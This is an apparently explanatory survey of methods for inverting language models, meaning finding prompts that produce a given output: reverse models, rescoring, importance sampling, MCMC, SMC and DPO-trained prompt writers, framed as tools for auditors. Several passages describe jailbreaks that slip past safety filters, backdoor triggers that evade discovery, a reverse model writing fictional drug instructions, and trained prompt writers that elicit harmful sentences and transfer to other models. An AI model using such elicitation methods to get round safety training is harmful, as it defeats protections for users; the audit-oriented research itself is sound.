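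According to their abstract, Pfau and colleagues' method beat GCG, then the state of the art, at raising the probability of toxic continuations from Pythia-160m. Its prefixes were also more likely than GCG's to produce toxic responses from Llama 2, which was not used in the search. The abstract gives no figures for either comparison. In another version, they claim that reverse models efficiently find natural-language prompts for specified outputs and outperform gradient-based techniques, despite "the inherent difficulty of reverse prediction".

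The transfer to Llama 2 makes sense, because a reverse model proposes words that tend to precede the target in ordinary text, and most language models learn from ordinary text. GCG uses the gradients of one model, so its prompts can rely on peculiarities that another model may not have. Pythia-160m was also a favourable target because it is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data and has not been trained further as an assistant.

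Papadopoulos and colleagues note that Pfau and colleagues measured slightly better accuracy when predicting backwards than forwards. They don't think this casts doubt on their own result, because their experiments were much larger and more tightly controlled. For a model of 160 million parameters, the gap between the two directions in English is only about half a percent.

### Time-reversed models at Google

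*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, by Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, compares two ways of generating a question from an answer. The first prompts an ordinary model with "Generate a question that would result in the following answer". The second uses TRLM-Ba, a model pre-trained from scratch on text with its tokens in reverse order and then trained to follow instructions, also in reverse. Both models have the same architecture and training text.

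TRLM-Ba and the prompted forward model both estimate P(q|a), and both are valid in principle, because the product rule lets a model write the question in either direction once it has the answer. In a test of which estimate was more useful, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of 805 questions, and each method picked the answer after which the original question was most probable. A GPT-4 judge then compared the picks with GPT-4's own answers. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, TRLM-Ba's picks won 32.4% of the time and the prompted forward model's won 29.2%. Both beat the 27.1% from letting Gemini pick by its own forward probabilities. However, the prompted forward model ranked documents better than TRLM-Ba in a search for medical documents that answer a plain-English question.

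Yerram and colleagues also had the models write questions to help a safety filter catch jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer because it is disguised so that the filter and the model's safety training don't catch it. The researchers generated several questions that might have led to the answer and ran the filter on those. If the filter rejected more than a set number of them, the system withheld the answer.

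The test used harmful questions that a filter based on GPT-3.5 had let through. With the limit set at four rejected questions, the pre-trained TRLM-Ba caught 8 of 11 plainly worded questions and about 35% of the jailbreaks. It wrongly blocked 2% of an easy set of harmless questions and none of a hard set. The prompted forward model caught about 44% of the jailbreaks but wrongly blocked 12% of the hard harmless questions.

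The filter relies on the reverse model producing a different prompt from the one that was used. Yerram and colleagues explain that the model maps a jailbreak back to the "naive" kind of query seen in training, which the filter can recognise. Someone trying to find the jailbreak itself would get a plain question instead.

### LEDOM

LEDOM is an open reverse model in two sizes, 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues trained a forward model of each size on the same data for comparison.

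Much of what the model writes backwards is the kind of text an investigator would want. Given the ending "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", it wrote a backstory about a hard-working graduate who had a good job but didn't want to do it for life. Given a worked answer multiplying three eggs a day by seven days, it wrote a word problem about a cat that eats eggs. For the line "Now I become death, the destroyer of worlds", it wrote about Robert Oppenheimer and the first atomic test. For the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", it supplied J.K. Rowling.

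It also wrote detailed instructions for making a fictional drug when given a closing line that congratulated the reader on having learned how. Yin and colleagues point out that existing safety mechanisms don't carry over to backward generation. This may help auditors, since a reverse model that refused to write the lead-up to a harmful sentence would be useless for finding prompts that cause it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model succeeds. Yin and colleagues also didn't check whether a forward model would produce the endings when given the beginnings.

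LEDOM mostly did worse than its forward counterpart on standard benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 1.2% of a set of programming tasks, against 13.4% for the forward model. It scored 39.1% against 57.3% on trivia questions, and 1.7% against 16.8% on school mathematics. Making the model larger didn't remove the problem, since the smaller version narrowly beat its counterpart on a set of yes-or-no questions but the larger one fell far behind on them.

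These scores are weak evidence about inversion, because LEDOM received each question with its tokens reversed and had to generate the answer, also reversed. In reading order, this puts the answer before the question, which is rare in ordinary text. In inversion, the model receives the answer and generates what came before it, which matches the order it was trained on. The programming result is still a concern when the target is code, since it suggests that LEDOM has trouble writing programs backwards at all.

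Yin and colleagues tested something closer to inversion when they used LEDOM to choose among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem. They combined each solution's forward probability with the probability LEDOM assigned to the problem given that solution. On a competition with 30 problems, this raised one model's score from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems. The gains on larger sets were smaller but mostly in the same direction. They had first fine-tuned LEDOM on mathematical text, and they acknowledge that it has not been established how good its estimates are on unfamiliar kinds of text.

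### The corpus and the target model

The probabilities that a reverse model learns describe its training corpus. An investigator wants to know about one particular target model. If C stands for probabilities in the corpus, an ideal reverse model gives

R(q|a) ∝ C(a|q) × C(q)

while the target model's posterior is proportional to P(a|q) × P(q). The two agree if the target continues each prompt just as the corpus does, and if people write prompts as often as the same words appear in the corpus. For a base model trained on similar text, the first condition may roughly hold. For an assistant, both can fail badly.

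A reverse model learns what text tends to precede an output in its training corpus, which may differ from the prompts that make the target model produce that output. For example, a chatbot mostly produces "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" after requests that its developers trained it to refuse, but in novels the sentence might follow a customer's question to a shop assistant. A reverse model trained on many novels and few chatbot transcripts would generate shop scenes, and the chatbot might respond to such a scene by praising the dialogue instead of refusing. The worst case is a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the corpus, because nothing in the reverse model's training makes it likely to generate the trigger.

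Li and colleagues contrast their work with that of Pfau and colleagues by saying that they want to invert a specific model, whereas a reverse model pre-trained on general text inverts natural language in general.

### Rescoring with the target model

The simplest remedy is to sample a batch of prompts from the reverse model and score them with the target model. The investigator puts each prompt into the format that the target model expects and computes the likelihood of the target output after it. Scoring takes one forward pass per prompt and no gradients.

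For this invented example, the target model is a chatbot and the target output is again "Charles Darwin". A long run of sampling from a reverse model has produced these three prefixes, among others:

| Prefix | Reverse model's probability R(q\|a) | Target model's likelihood P(a\|q) | R × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the famous naturalist" | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.76 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
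| "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The reverse model scores the fragment "the famous naturalist" far above the other prompts, because books often contain the phrase "the famous naturalist Charles Darwin". A chatbot that receives only the fragment will probably ask which naturalist the user means. Ranking the prompts by the target model's likelihood moves the fragment from first place to last and puts the question about the book first.

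Multiplying the two scores is a mistake: it puts the fragment first again, as the last column shows. R(q|a) already includes the likelihood of the answer after the prompt in the corpus, so the product counts likelihood twice, once from the corpus and once from the target model. Multiplying the target model's likelihood by a prior instead ranks prompts by their posterior probability. The number of times each prompt appears in the batch still reflects the corpus. Importance weights, or a Markov chain started from the reverse model's samples, can correct this.

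Rescoring can't find a prompt that the reverse model doesn't generate. If one draw in a hundred works on the target model, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if the only working prompt is a planted trigger with probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reverse model, no feasible number of draws will help. Pfau and colleagues' beam search is less exposed to this problem than rescoring at the end, because the forward model influences each token, but it still selects tokens from the reverse model's candidates. Loosening that restriction allows stranger prompts, including the unreadable strings that a reverse model would otherwise exclude.

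### Training on the target model's own outputs

The other remedy is to change what the reverse model learns from. The investigator collects prompts, runs the target model on them, and trains a second model to predict each prompt from the target's output. For a given output a, the average training loss is

−Σ P(q|a) × log R(q|a)

summed over all prompts q. This is smallest when R(q|a) equals P(q|a), so a perfectly trained model would draw from the target model's posterior. The prior P(q) is then the distribution of the collected prompts. If they all come from a homework website, the model will write homework questions.

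Training can start from an existing forward model, which takes less compute than starting from scratch. When Yu and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on reversed text, the loss was high at first but dropped within a few steps, though it stayed above the forward loss. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also started from an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and trained it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their training pairs were questions and answers from a public dataset rather than outputs of the target model, but they also fine-tuned the target on that dataset, which makes its outputs more like the training answers.

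Li and colleagues first fine-tune their prompt-writing model on data collected for the specific target model. They then apply direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They treat one prompt as better than another if it leads the target model to give the desired output a higher log-probability. In effect, this trains the prompt-writing model to favour the prompts that rescoring would select, so fewer of its later proposals fail.

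The extra step matters because auditors care about outputs that the target model rarely produces, such as threats. A model trained only on the target's usual outputs will have seen many polite answers and perhaps no threats, so it has to extrapolate from the polite answers to find a prompt that leads to a threat. Li and colleagues' reward doesn't require the target to have produced the output on its own, because the target can assign a probability to any text. They report that their method also works on strings that no model generated. However, each new version of the target changes those probabilities, so the prompt-writing model must at least be checked again and may need retraining.

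## Sampling prompts from the posterior distribution

Sampling from the posterior, P(q|a), shows which kinds of prompt lead to an output, and in what proportion. A search for the best prompt doesn't show how typical its result is. Suppose an auditor samples a hundred prompts for a threatening sentence, and 97 of them tell the model to write that sentence while three are ordinary complaints about a late parcel. The threat mostly comes from people who ask for it, but the three complaints are worth investigating. A search for the single most probable prompt would probably have returned one like the 97, and the auditor would have missed the complaints.

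If a kind of prompt makes up 3% of the posterior, 100 independent draws have about a 5% chance of missing it. Measuring its share to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 independent draws.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to get exact draws. The investigator draws a prompt from the prior, lets the target model answer, and keeps the prompt only if the answer is the target output. On average this takes 1/P(a) attempts per prompt kept. In the earlier invented table for "Charles Darwin", P(a) is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so each draw would take about three trillion attempts. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used rejection sampling on a related problem, sampling a model's responses to fixed prompts. They generated a billion responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to collect exact samples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. The other methods avoid most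 of the wasted attempts but only approximate the posterior.

### Weighting the draws of a reverse model

A reverse language model proposes sensible prompts cheaply, but in the proportions of its training corpus. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by giving each draw the weight

w(q) = P(q) × P(a|q) / R(q|a)

where R(q|a) is the probability that the reverse model writes q before the ending a. The numerator is proportional to how often the prompt should turn up, and the denominator is how often it does. To estimate the share of one kind of prompt, the investigator adds up the weights of that kind and divides by the total weight. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of P(a), the overall probability of the output. If the reverse model matched the posterior exactly, every weight would equal P(a), as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language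 Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out. The more uneven the weights, the worse the estimate.

The three prefixes from the rescoring example show how uneven they can get. The priors here are again invented.

| Prompt | P(q) | P(a\|q) | R(q\|a) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the famous naturalist" | 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.76 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
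| "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" | 10⁻¹² | 0.30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

In ten million draws, the reverse model would on average write the fragment about 3,000 times, the question about the book twice, and the question about the ship 0.4 times. If everything else has negligible weight, two draws out of ten million account for nearly the whole estimate. The ship question's true share of the posterior is about 4%. If the book question is drawn twice, the estimate of that share is 9% when the ship question is drawn once and zero when it isn't drawn.

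A low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the usual warning sign of a bad sample, and here it is about 2. But it can also be high when the sample is bad, because it is computed only from the prompts that were drawn. If neither question had been drawn, the batch would have contained 3,000 fragments with identical small weights, and the effective sample size would have been at least 3,000.

To compare two individual prompts, it is enough to multiply each one's likelihood by its prior. Comparing kinds of prompt requires the weights, because a single kind, such as questions about the book, includes thousands of possible wordings, too many to list.

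Importance sampling has worked well on a much smaller problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a transformer with one, two or four layers choose a given next token, which is P(a) for a one-token output. They ran about four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, with which plain sampling almost never produces the target token even once. Their importance samplers favoured inputs that raised the target token's score, then used the weights to correct for this bias. These samplers beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction curve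 to each one's estimates, because their error measure can't handle an estimate of zero. The results therefore probably make the raw estimates look somewhat more accurate than they were.

### Editing one prompt many times

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps a single prompt and edits it over and over. A rule for accepting or rejecting edits ensures that, in the long run, the chain spends time on each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. BayesPrompt, by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, uses the classical version, Metropolis–Hastings. Each step goes as follows:

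1. Choose a type of edit: replacement with probability 0.6, insertion with 0.2 or deletion with 0.2. A replacement changes at most two tokens.
2. Choose a position at random. For a replacement or insertion, draw the new token either from the forward model, given the words to its left, or from a reverse model, given the words to its right and the answer.
3. Move from the current prompt q to the edited prompt q′ with probability α. Otherwise stay at q, which then counts once more.

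The acceptance probability is

α = min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q|q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′|q)])

where P(a, q) is likelihood times prior, and Q(q′|q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the chain is at q. The intractable P(a) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose the chain is at "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and the proposal replaces "wrote" with "published". The joint log-probability, log P(a, q), falls by 2. The forward model proposes "published" after "Who" with probability 0.02, and would propose "wrote" there with probability 0.05. The position has the same chance in both directions, so it drops out, and

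α = e⁻² × 0.05 / 0.02 ≈ 0.135 × 2.5 ≈ 0.34

The chain makes this edit about one time in three. The factor of 2.5 compensates for the forward model proposing "wrote" 2.5 times as often as "published". Without it, the chain would spend too much time on words that the forward model proposes often.

When the same forward model supplies both the prior and the proposals, the new token's own probability cancels out of the acceptance rule. Of the fall of 2 in the example, 0.92 comes from "published" being less likely than "wrote" after "Who", and this part cancels. The remaining 1.08 comes from the rest of the question and the answer, so the acceptance probability is e^(−1.08), or about 0.34. Acceptance therefore depends on how well the later words follow from the new token, but the forward model proposes that token without using the later words, so most proposals will fail. The reverse model instead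 uses the later words and the answer, but not the earlier words.

BayesPrompt's prior ignores where a prompt ends, which is a more serious omission when moves can change the prompt's length. For every length, the probabilities of all prompts of that length add up to 1, so nothing in the prior stops the chain from drifting towards longer and longer prompts. Setting a maximum length or including the probability of an end-of-prompt token would fix this.

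Each chain gets a warm start from a question written by the reverse model.

### Has the chain mixed?

A chain's prompts are draws from the posterior only once the chain has mixed, meaning that its current prompt no longer depends on where it started. Nando Tezoh and colleagues say that their sampler is well mixed and give two pieces of evidence.

Chains with forward proposals and chains with reverse proposals reach the same average joint log-probability over 371 answers. But both sets of chains start from the reverse model's questions, so they could agree because neither has moved far from those questions. The average also doesn't show which prompts the chains visit. If one chain were stuck on questions about the book and another on questions about a ship, with similar joint probabilities, their log-probability curves would look alike.

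The other is a low, stable acceptance rate of about 0.02, which they attribute to the chains starting in regions of high probability and making "local, precise" updates. But if the chains had mixed, their starting points couldn't affect the long-run acceptance rate, which depends on the posterior and the proposals. A simpler explanation is that most of the proposals are bad, as one would expect when they ignore half of the sentence. At this rate a chain accepts about 20 edits in 1,000 steps, or two per token for a ten-token question. That may be enough to reword a question but hardly enough to change its subject.

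Moving from prompts about the book to prompts about the ship by small edits is especially difficult, because the chain must pass through improbable prompts like "Who sailed The Origin of Species?" If such a prompt has a joint log-probability 15 lower than the current prompt's, and the proposal factors roughly balance, the chain accepts the step about three times in ten million. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives the difficulty of designing proposals for distributions with several separate peaks as a reason to look beyond MCMC for language. Better proposals would help, and Wu and Hilton adapt GCG to make them, using the gradient to favour replacement tokens that should raise the target's score. But their chain also changes one token at a time, so it must pass through the same kind of improbable prompts.

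BayesPrompt keeps only the final prompt of each chain, which is valid because the last state of a mixed chain is a fair draw from the posterior. But one draw per answer can't show the proportions of prompts on different subjects, which are the main reason to sample. To estimate them, an investigator would have to run many chains for the same answer or keep widely spaced prompts from one long chain. Starting several chains from very different questions would also test mixing, because the proportions should end up the same in all of them.

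The prompts can still be useful, because the method doesn't need to mix to improve a reverse model's question. They were also much more readable than the prompts from the gradient searches. However, the evidence doesn't establish that they represent the posterior.

### Growing many prompts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows a set of partial prompts, called particles, one token at a time. After each step, it applies importance weights to the particles and resamples them, duplicating promising ones and dropping poor ones. This concentrates computation on promising prompts, whereas ordinary importance sampling completes every prompt before weighting any of them.

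The difficulty is in judging an incomplete prompt. "Who wrote The" doesn't yet lead to "Charles Darwin", though it may after a few more words. Zhao and colleagues train a twist function, ψ, to estimate the prospects of each partial text. The ideal twist for inversion is the probability that the target output will follow once the target model has finished writing the prompt itself. If q₁…q_t is the partial prompt and S is the distribution that proposes tokens, a particle's weight at step t is

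w_t = [P(q_t|q₁…q_{t−1}) / S(q_t|q₁…q_{t−1})] × ψ(q₁…q_t) / ψ(q₁…q_{t−1})

The first factor corrects for the proposal distribution, as in ordinary importance sampling, and the second measures how much the new token has improved the particle's chance of producing the target output.

For an invented step with four particles, suppose that the target model itself proposes the tokens, so the first factor is 1.

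| Particle | Twist before the new token | Twist after it | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which naturalist" | 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 | 3.0 |
| "Who wrote" | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 1.0 |
| "Who won" | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| "How do" | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Four particles are too few in practice, since "Who wrote" would be lost by chance about one time in three. A bad twist can also eliminate a good prompt early. But the final weights use the true likelihood, so the answer is still correct with enough particles.

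In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested inversion on a small scale. A 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 25 tokens. The last ten tokens were the target, and the task was to sample the 15 tokens before them from the posterior. They measured success by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖r) is the average of log(p/r) over draws from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If p is the posterior and r is the sampler's distribution, a high KL(p‖r) means that the sampler misses prompts it should find, while a high KL(r‖p) means that it produces prompts it shouldn't.

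Over 2,000 targets, the average KL divergence from the posterior to the sampler was 8.9 for the paper's own method of training twists and 7.4 for the best alternative. It was only 4.9 for a model trained directly to predict the first 15 tokens from the last ten. This direct model also had the lowest divergence in the other direction, at 13.3, compared with 20.3 for the best twist. As a rule of thumb, importance sampling needs about e^KL draws before its estimates are reliable, which is about 130 draws for the direct model and 7,000 for a divergence of 8.9. These figures are for single draws without resampling, so a full SMC run might close some of the gap.

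The direct model had exact training data, because when the target model writes a text from left to right, the beginning is an exact draw from the posterior given the ending. Such draws can also test any sampler, including BayesPrompt's. An investigator can draw a question from the prior, let the target model answer it, and check whether the real question looks like a typical draw from the sampler for that answer. Zhao and colleagues also use one exact draw to obtain an upper bound on log P(a). An ordinary run of the sampler gives a lower bound, and if the two are close, the sampler must be close to the posterior. Exact draws are available only for outputs that the model has actually produced, but an auditor often wants prompts for an output that nobody has seen yet.

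Later papers use the same weights to control what a model writes. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025), a second language model proposes the tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) replaces the twist with a "shaping function" and proves that proposing tokens in proportion to it minimises the variance of each weight update. For prompts, it might be easier to grow the particles leftwards from the answer with a reverse model, as in Pfau and colleagues' beam search. The target model can score those partial prompts directly, so this approach needs no trained twist. An SMC version would resample partial prompts in proportion to their weights instead of keeping only the best few.

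### Training a model to write posterior samples

MCMC and SMC spend computing on every new target. Li and colleagues move most of that work into training, by fitting a prompt-writing model whose draws should come from the posterior for any target it receives. Statisticians call this variational inference. Write r(q|a) for the model's distribution over prompts. With both weights at 1, the training objective given earlier becomes, for one target,

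J = Σ r(q|a) × [log P(a|q) + log P(q) − log r(q|a)]

summed over all prompts. By Bayes' rule, P(a|q) × P(q) equals P(q|a) × P(a), and substituting this gives

J = log P(a) − KL(r‖P(q|a))

The first part doesn't depend on the prompt-writing model. The divergence can't be negative and is zero only when r equals the posterior, so J is highest when the model draws from the posterior exactly. (Papers that write the objective as a loss to be minimised have the same solution with the sign reversed.)

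This objective penalizes a model surprisingly little for missing part of the posterior, so the model can easily end up producing a narrow range of prompts. A model that covered a fraction s of the posterior in the right proportions and ignored the rest would incur a penalty of only −log s. The penalty is 0.03 for leaving out a kind of prompt that makes up 3% of the posterior, and 0.69 for leaving out half of the posterior.

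The weights matter even more. With a weight of β₁ on variety and β₂ on fluency, the same argument gives an ideal model with

r(q|a) ∝ P(a|q)^(1/β₁) × P(q)^(β₂/β₁)

Li and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.1 for their main string experiment, and a first stage of training that corresponds to 0.1 for both. For the three prompts in the earlier table of objectives, the ideal shares are:

| Prompt | Both weights 1 | Both weights 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.1 |
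|---|---|---|---|
| "Which naturalist sailed on the Beagle?" | 97% | 0.1% | 24% |
| "Repeat after me: Charles Darwin" | 3% | 99.9% | 76% |
| An unreadable string | about 0 | about 0 | 0.004% |

With both weights at 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, so the modest advantage of a request to repeat the name becomes overwhelming. Raising the weight on variety to 0.6 brings back some of the questions but flattens the prior, which is now raised only to the power of one sixth. The unreadable string has a small share by itself, but if 10²⁰ such strings worked equally well, together they would take up almost the whole distribution. So the weights used in practice don't produce the posterior, and something other than the objective must keep the prompts readable. Li and colleagues observe that starting from a pretrained language model by itself pushes the prompts towards fluent text.

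### From supervised data to Frank–Wolfe

Training has three stages. In the string experiment, the target model was the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, and the prompt-writing model began as a copy of it.

In the first, supervised stage, Li and colleagues took a million 64-token passages from web pages, generated a continuation of each with the target model by greedy decoding, and trained the prompt-writing model to predict the passage from the continuation. The model learned to write prompts about the right subject, but they often failed to produce the exact target. Greedy decoding may contribute to this, because the training data never pairs an output with a prompt that gives it a 10% chance but produces something else under greedy decoding.

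The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model wrote five prompts for each of 25,000 further targets, and training compared them in pairs. In theory, DPO maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. Li and colleagues derive their objective by treating the prior, P(q), as the reference. In their pseudocode, though, the reference is the prompt-writing model after supervised training, which already approximates the posterior. The likelihood therefore counts twice, through the reference and through the reward, which pushes the model even harder towards the prompts that work best. The comparisons also treat a tiny advantage between prompts the same as a large one.

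Some runs at this stage collapsed onto the "repeat after me" prompts from earlier, as expected from the calculation above. For a target about the red panda's size and habitat, the DPO model wrote a prompt that contained most of the target almost word for word.

The third stage tries to undo the collapse with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimising by repeatedly solving a simpler problem and averaging the solutions. Here each round trains a new model by DPO with the reward

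log P(a|q) − λ log r_old(q|a)

where r_old is the average of the models from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂, or 0.5. A prompt that the earlier models write often gets a lower reward. Copying prompts fall into this category after the first round, so the next model has to find something else. The final sampler is an equal mixture of the models from all the rounds, and the DPO model counts as the first.

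For the red panda target, the second round produced something like an animal fact sheet that broke off mid-measurement, and the third produced a news report that broke off the same way. Both lead naturally into the target, which begins partway through a description of the animal's size.

Li and colleagues tested each stage on 4,096 targets that the model had generated from known passages. The scores are log-probabilities of the target, presumably averaged per token, since a total of −1.2 would mean that the model reproduced whole passages word for word about 30% of the time.

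| Model | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO raised the average score and cut the entropy by more than half. The second round produced more varied prompts, but they worked less well than the supervised model's. The mixture's average score and entropy are the means of the four rounds' values. But its best prompts beat those of every individual round, which suggests that different approaches suit different targets. When the process was extended to nine rounds, results improved little after about the fourth.

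Higher entropy doesn't always mean more kinds of prompt. A second test used 574 harmful sentences as targets and counted a success when at least one of 25 prompts made the target model produce the sentence exactly under greedy decoding. The supervised model succeeded on 2.6% of the targets and DPO on 98.8%. Success stayed above 95% in the later rounds, while entropy rose from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth. But the paper's example prompts, one from each round, all tell the model to reply with the target sentence, in increasingly garbled wording. The reward penalizes particular strings of tokens, so a model can often avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same request.

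After too many rounds of DPO on harmful sentences, performance also dropped sharply and the model began to write gibberish. Li and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety in the training data.

Other training methods aim at the same distribution. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* uses GFlowNet objectives to train a model to write each text with a probability proportional to a given score, such as likelihood times prior. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun and colleagues compared several of these methods, including GFlowNets and twist training, with plain fine-tuning on exact posterior samples. Across 21 tasks, none clearly improved on fine-tuning. Almost every specialised method was further from the posterior than fine-tuning with the same compute, and the advantage of the one exception, a GFlowNet result at the largest compute budget, was within the margin of error.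 Fine-tuning itself took about a million model runs to overtake methods that need little compute, such as a well-chosen system prompt.

Inversion should be somewhat easier than the tasks in *PosteriorBench*, where a method learns only whether a response shows the behaviour. In inversion, even a prompt that fails to produce the target can be scored by how likely it makes the exact target string. But the benchmark fixes the prompt and samples responses, so it is uncertain how well its ranking of methods applies to sampling prompts.

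### Whose prior?

The posterior depends partly on who the investigator assumes is writing the prompts, so even a perfect sampler's results depend on that assumption. In this invented example, the target model and its likelihoods stay the same, and only the assumed users change.

| Prompt | Likelihood | Share if schoolchildren write the prompts | Share if developers test the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
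| Question about the book | 0.76 | 90% | 14% |
| Question about the ship | 0.30 | 7% | 1% |
| Request to repeat the name | 0.95 | 3% | 85% |

Among the prompts that lead to this output, those from schoolchildren ask about the book, ask about the ship, or request a repetition in the ratio 40 to 8 to 1. For developers, the ratio is 4 to 1 to 20. Both posteriors are correct, but most of the prompts dictate the output only if the users are developers, and access to the target model can't determine which group is relevant.

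Most priors in the literature were chosen for convenience. Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a set of short factual questions, so their posterior describes people who ask such questions. Requests to repeat a name would be rare in such a sample, however common they are among chatbot users. Li and colleagues use the target model's own probability for the prompt. This makes sense for a base model, which learned from text of all kinds, but is more doubtful for an assistant, which developers mainly train to write replies rather than user messages. Wu and Hilton state their prior exactly, using eight distributions such as random hexadecimal characters and independently drawn English words. The resulting probability is well defined, but people don't write prompts like these. Xun and colleagues suggest using a language model that simulates users, but the results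 would then depend on how well the simulator represents them.

The supervised training data act as another prior. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a collection of real chatbot conversations, which may include attempts to get round safety training, with entirely synthetic ones. The targets were openings of harmful replies, such as "Sure, here is", and a second model judged whether the full reply was harmful. The success rate on the original target model, Llama-3.1 8B, stayed at 100%. But when they tried the resulting prompts on other models, the success rate fell from 98% to 88% on Llama-3.3 70B and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts found with synthetic data were evidently different in kind and less general.

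An investigator can measure this dependence without running the target model again by multiplying each draw's weight by P_new(q) / P_old(q), which converts the sample from one prior to another. If the mix of prompts barely changes across priors for several plausible groups of users, the proportions are probably safe to report. If it changes a lot, they mean little unless the prior is reported too. The conversion fails when the new prior favours prompts that are missing from the old sample, for the same reason that a few large weights ruin importance sampling. The probability of the output given each prompt doesn't depend on the prior, so the investigator can still say how reliably a question about the Beagle produces "Charles Darwin" without knowing how many people ask it.

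## Recovering the exact prompt that was used

The answer "Charles Darwin" is too short to identify the prompt as "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" But an investigator often has better evidence, such as a long response, several responses, the model's probabilities for each token, or even the numbers inside the network. How much of the prompt they can recover depends mainly on which of these they have.

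### Scoring a guess

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of test prompts that a method reproduces token for token. Most methods fail on most prompts, so researchers also report overlap scores, which give partial credit. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the guess's tokens that occur in the true prompt) and recall (the share of the true prompt's tokens that occur in the guess). BLEU counts the runs of words that the guess and the true prompt share, so word order matters. Cosine similarity compares embeddings of the two texts and should reflect how close they are in meaning.

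A guess can have a high overlap score and still contain an important mistake. If the guess is "Who published The Origin of Species?", and each word and the question mark count as one token, six of the seven tokens are right and token F1 is 86%. Exact match is zero, and the wrong word changes the answer to John Murray. Token F1 also ignores word order, so the true question with its words shuffled would score 100%.

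Cosine similarity is even more lenient. Nazir and Morris leave it out because it tends to be very high for every method. In one test by Skapars and colleagues, a method that put almost no tokens in the right place still averaged 61.5% cosine similarity.

### Hidden states

A transformer keeps a vector called a hidden state at every token position, and each layer updates it. The hidden state at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next-token distribution. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state at that position. An injective map never sends two inputs to the same output.

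The proof looks at the weights rather than the prompts. Take two prompts s and s′, and let θ stand for all the model's weights and r for the last state. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's embedding through unchanged, and if they differ only earlier, an attention head can attend to the first difference. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide, and the same holds for all prompts up to the maximum length, since there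 are finitely many pairs.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent bends and stretches the space of weights but, except on a set with zero volume, doesn't flatten it. A step therefore can't turn a region that has volume into one that has none.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between zero and one. Its guarantee would fail if somebody deliberately gave two tokens the same embedding. It guarantees only that the states differ, and the difference may be too small for a computer to represent. With 16-bit numbers, the 768 entries of the smallest GPT-2's last state can take at most 2^(16 × 768), or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, combinations of values. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum, so at that precision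 some of them must produce the same state.

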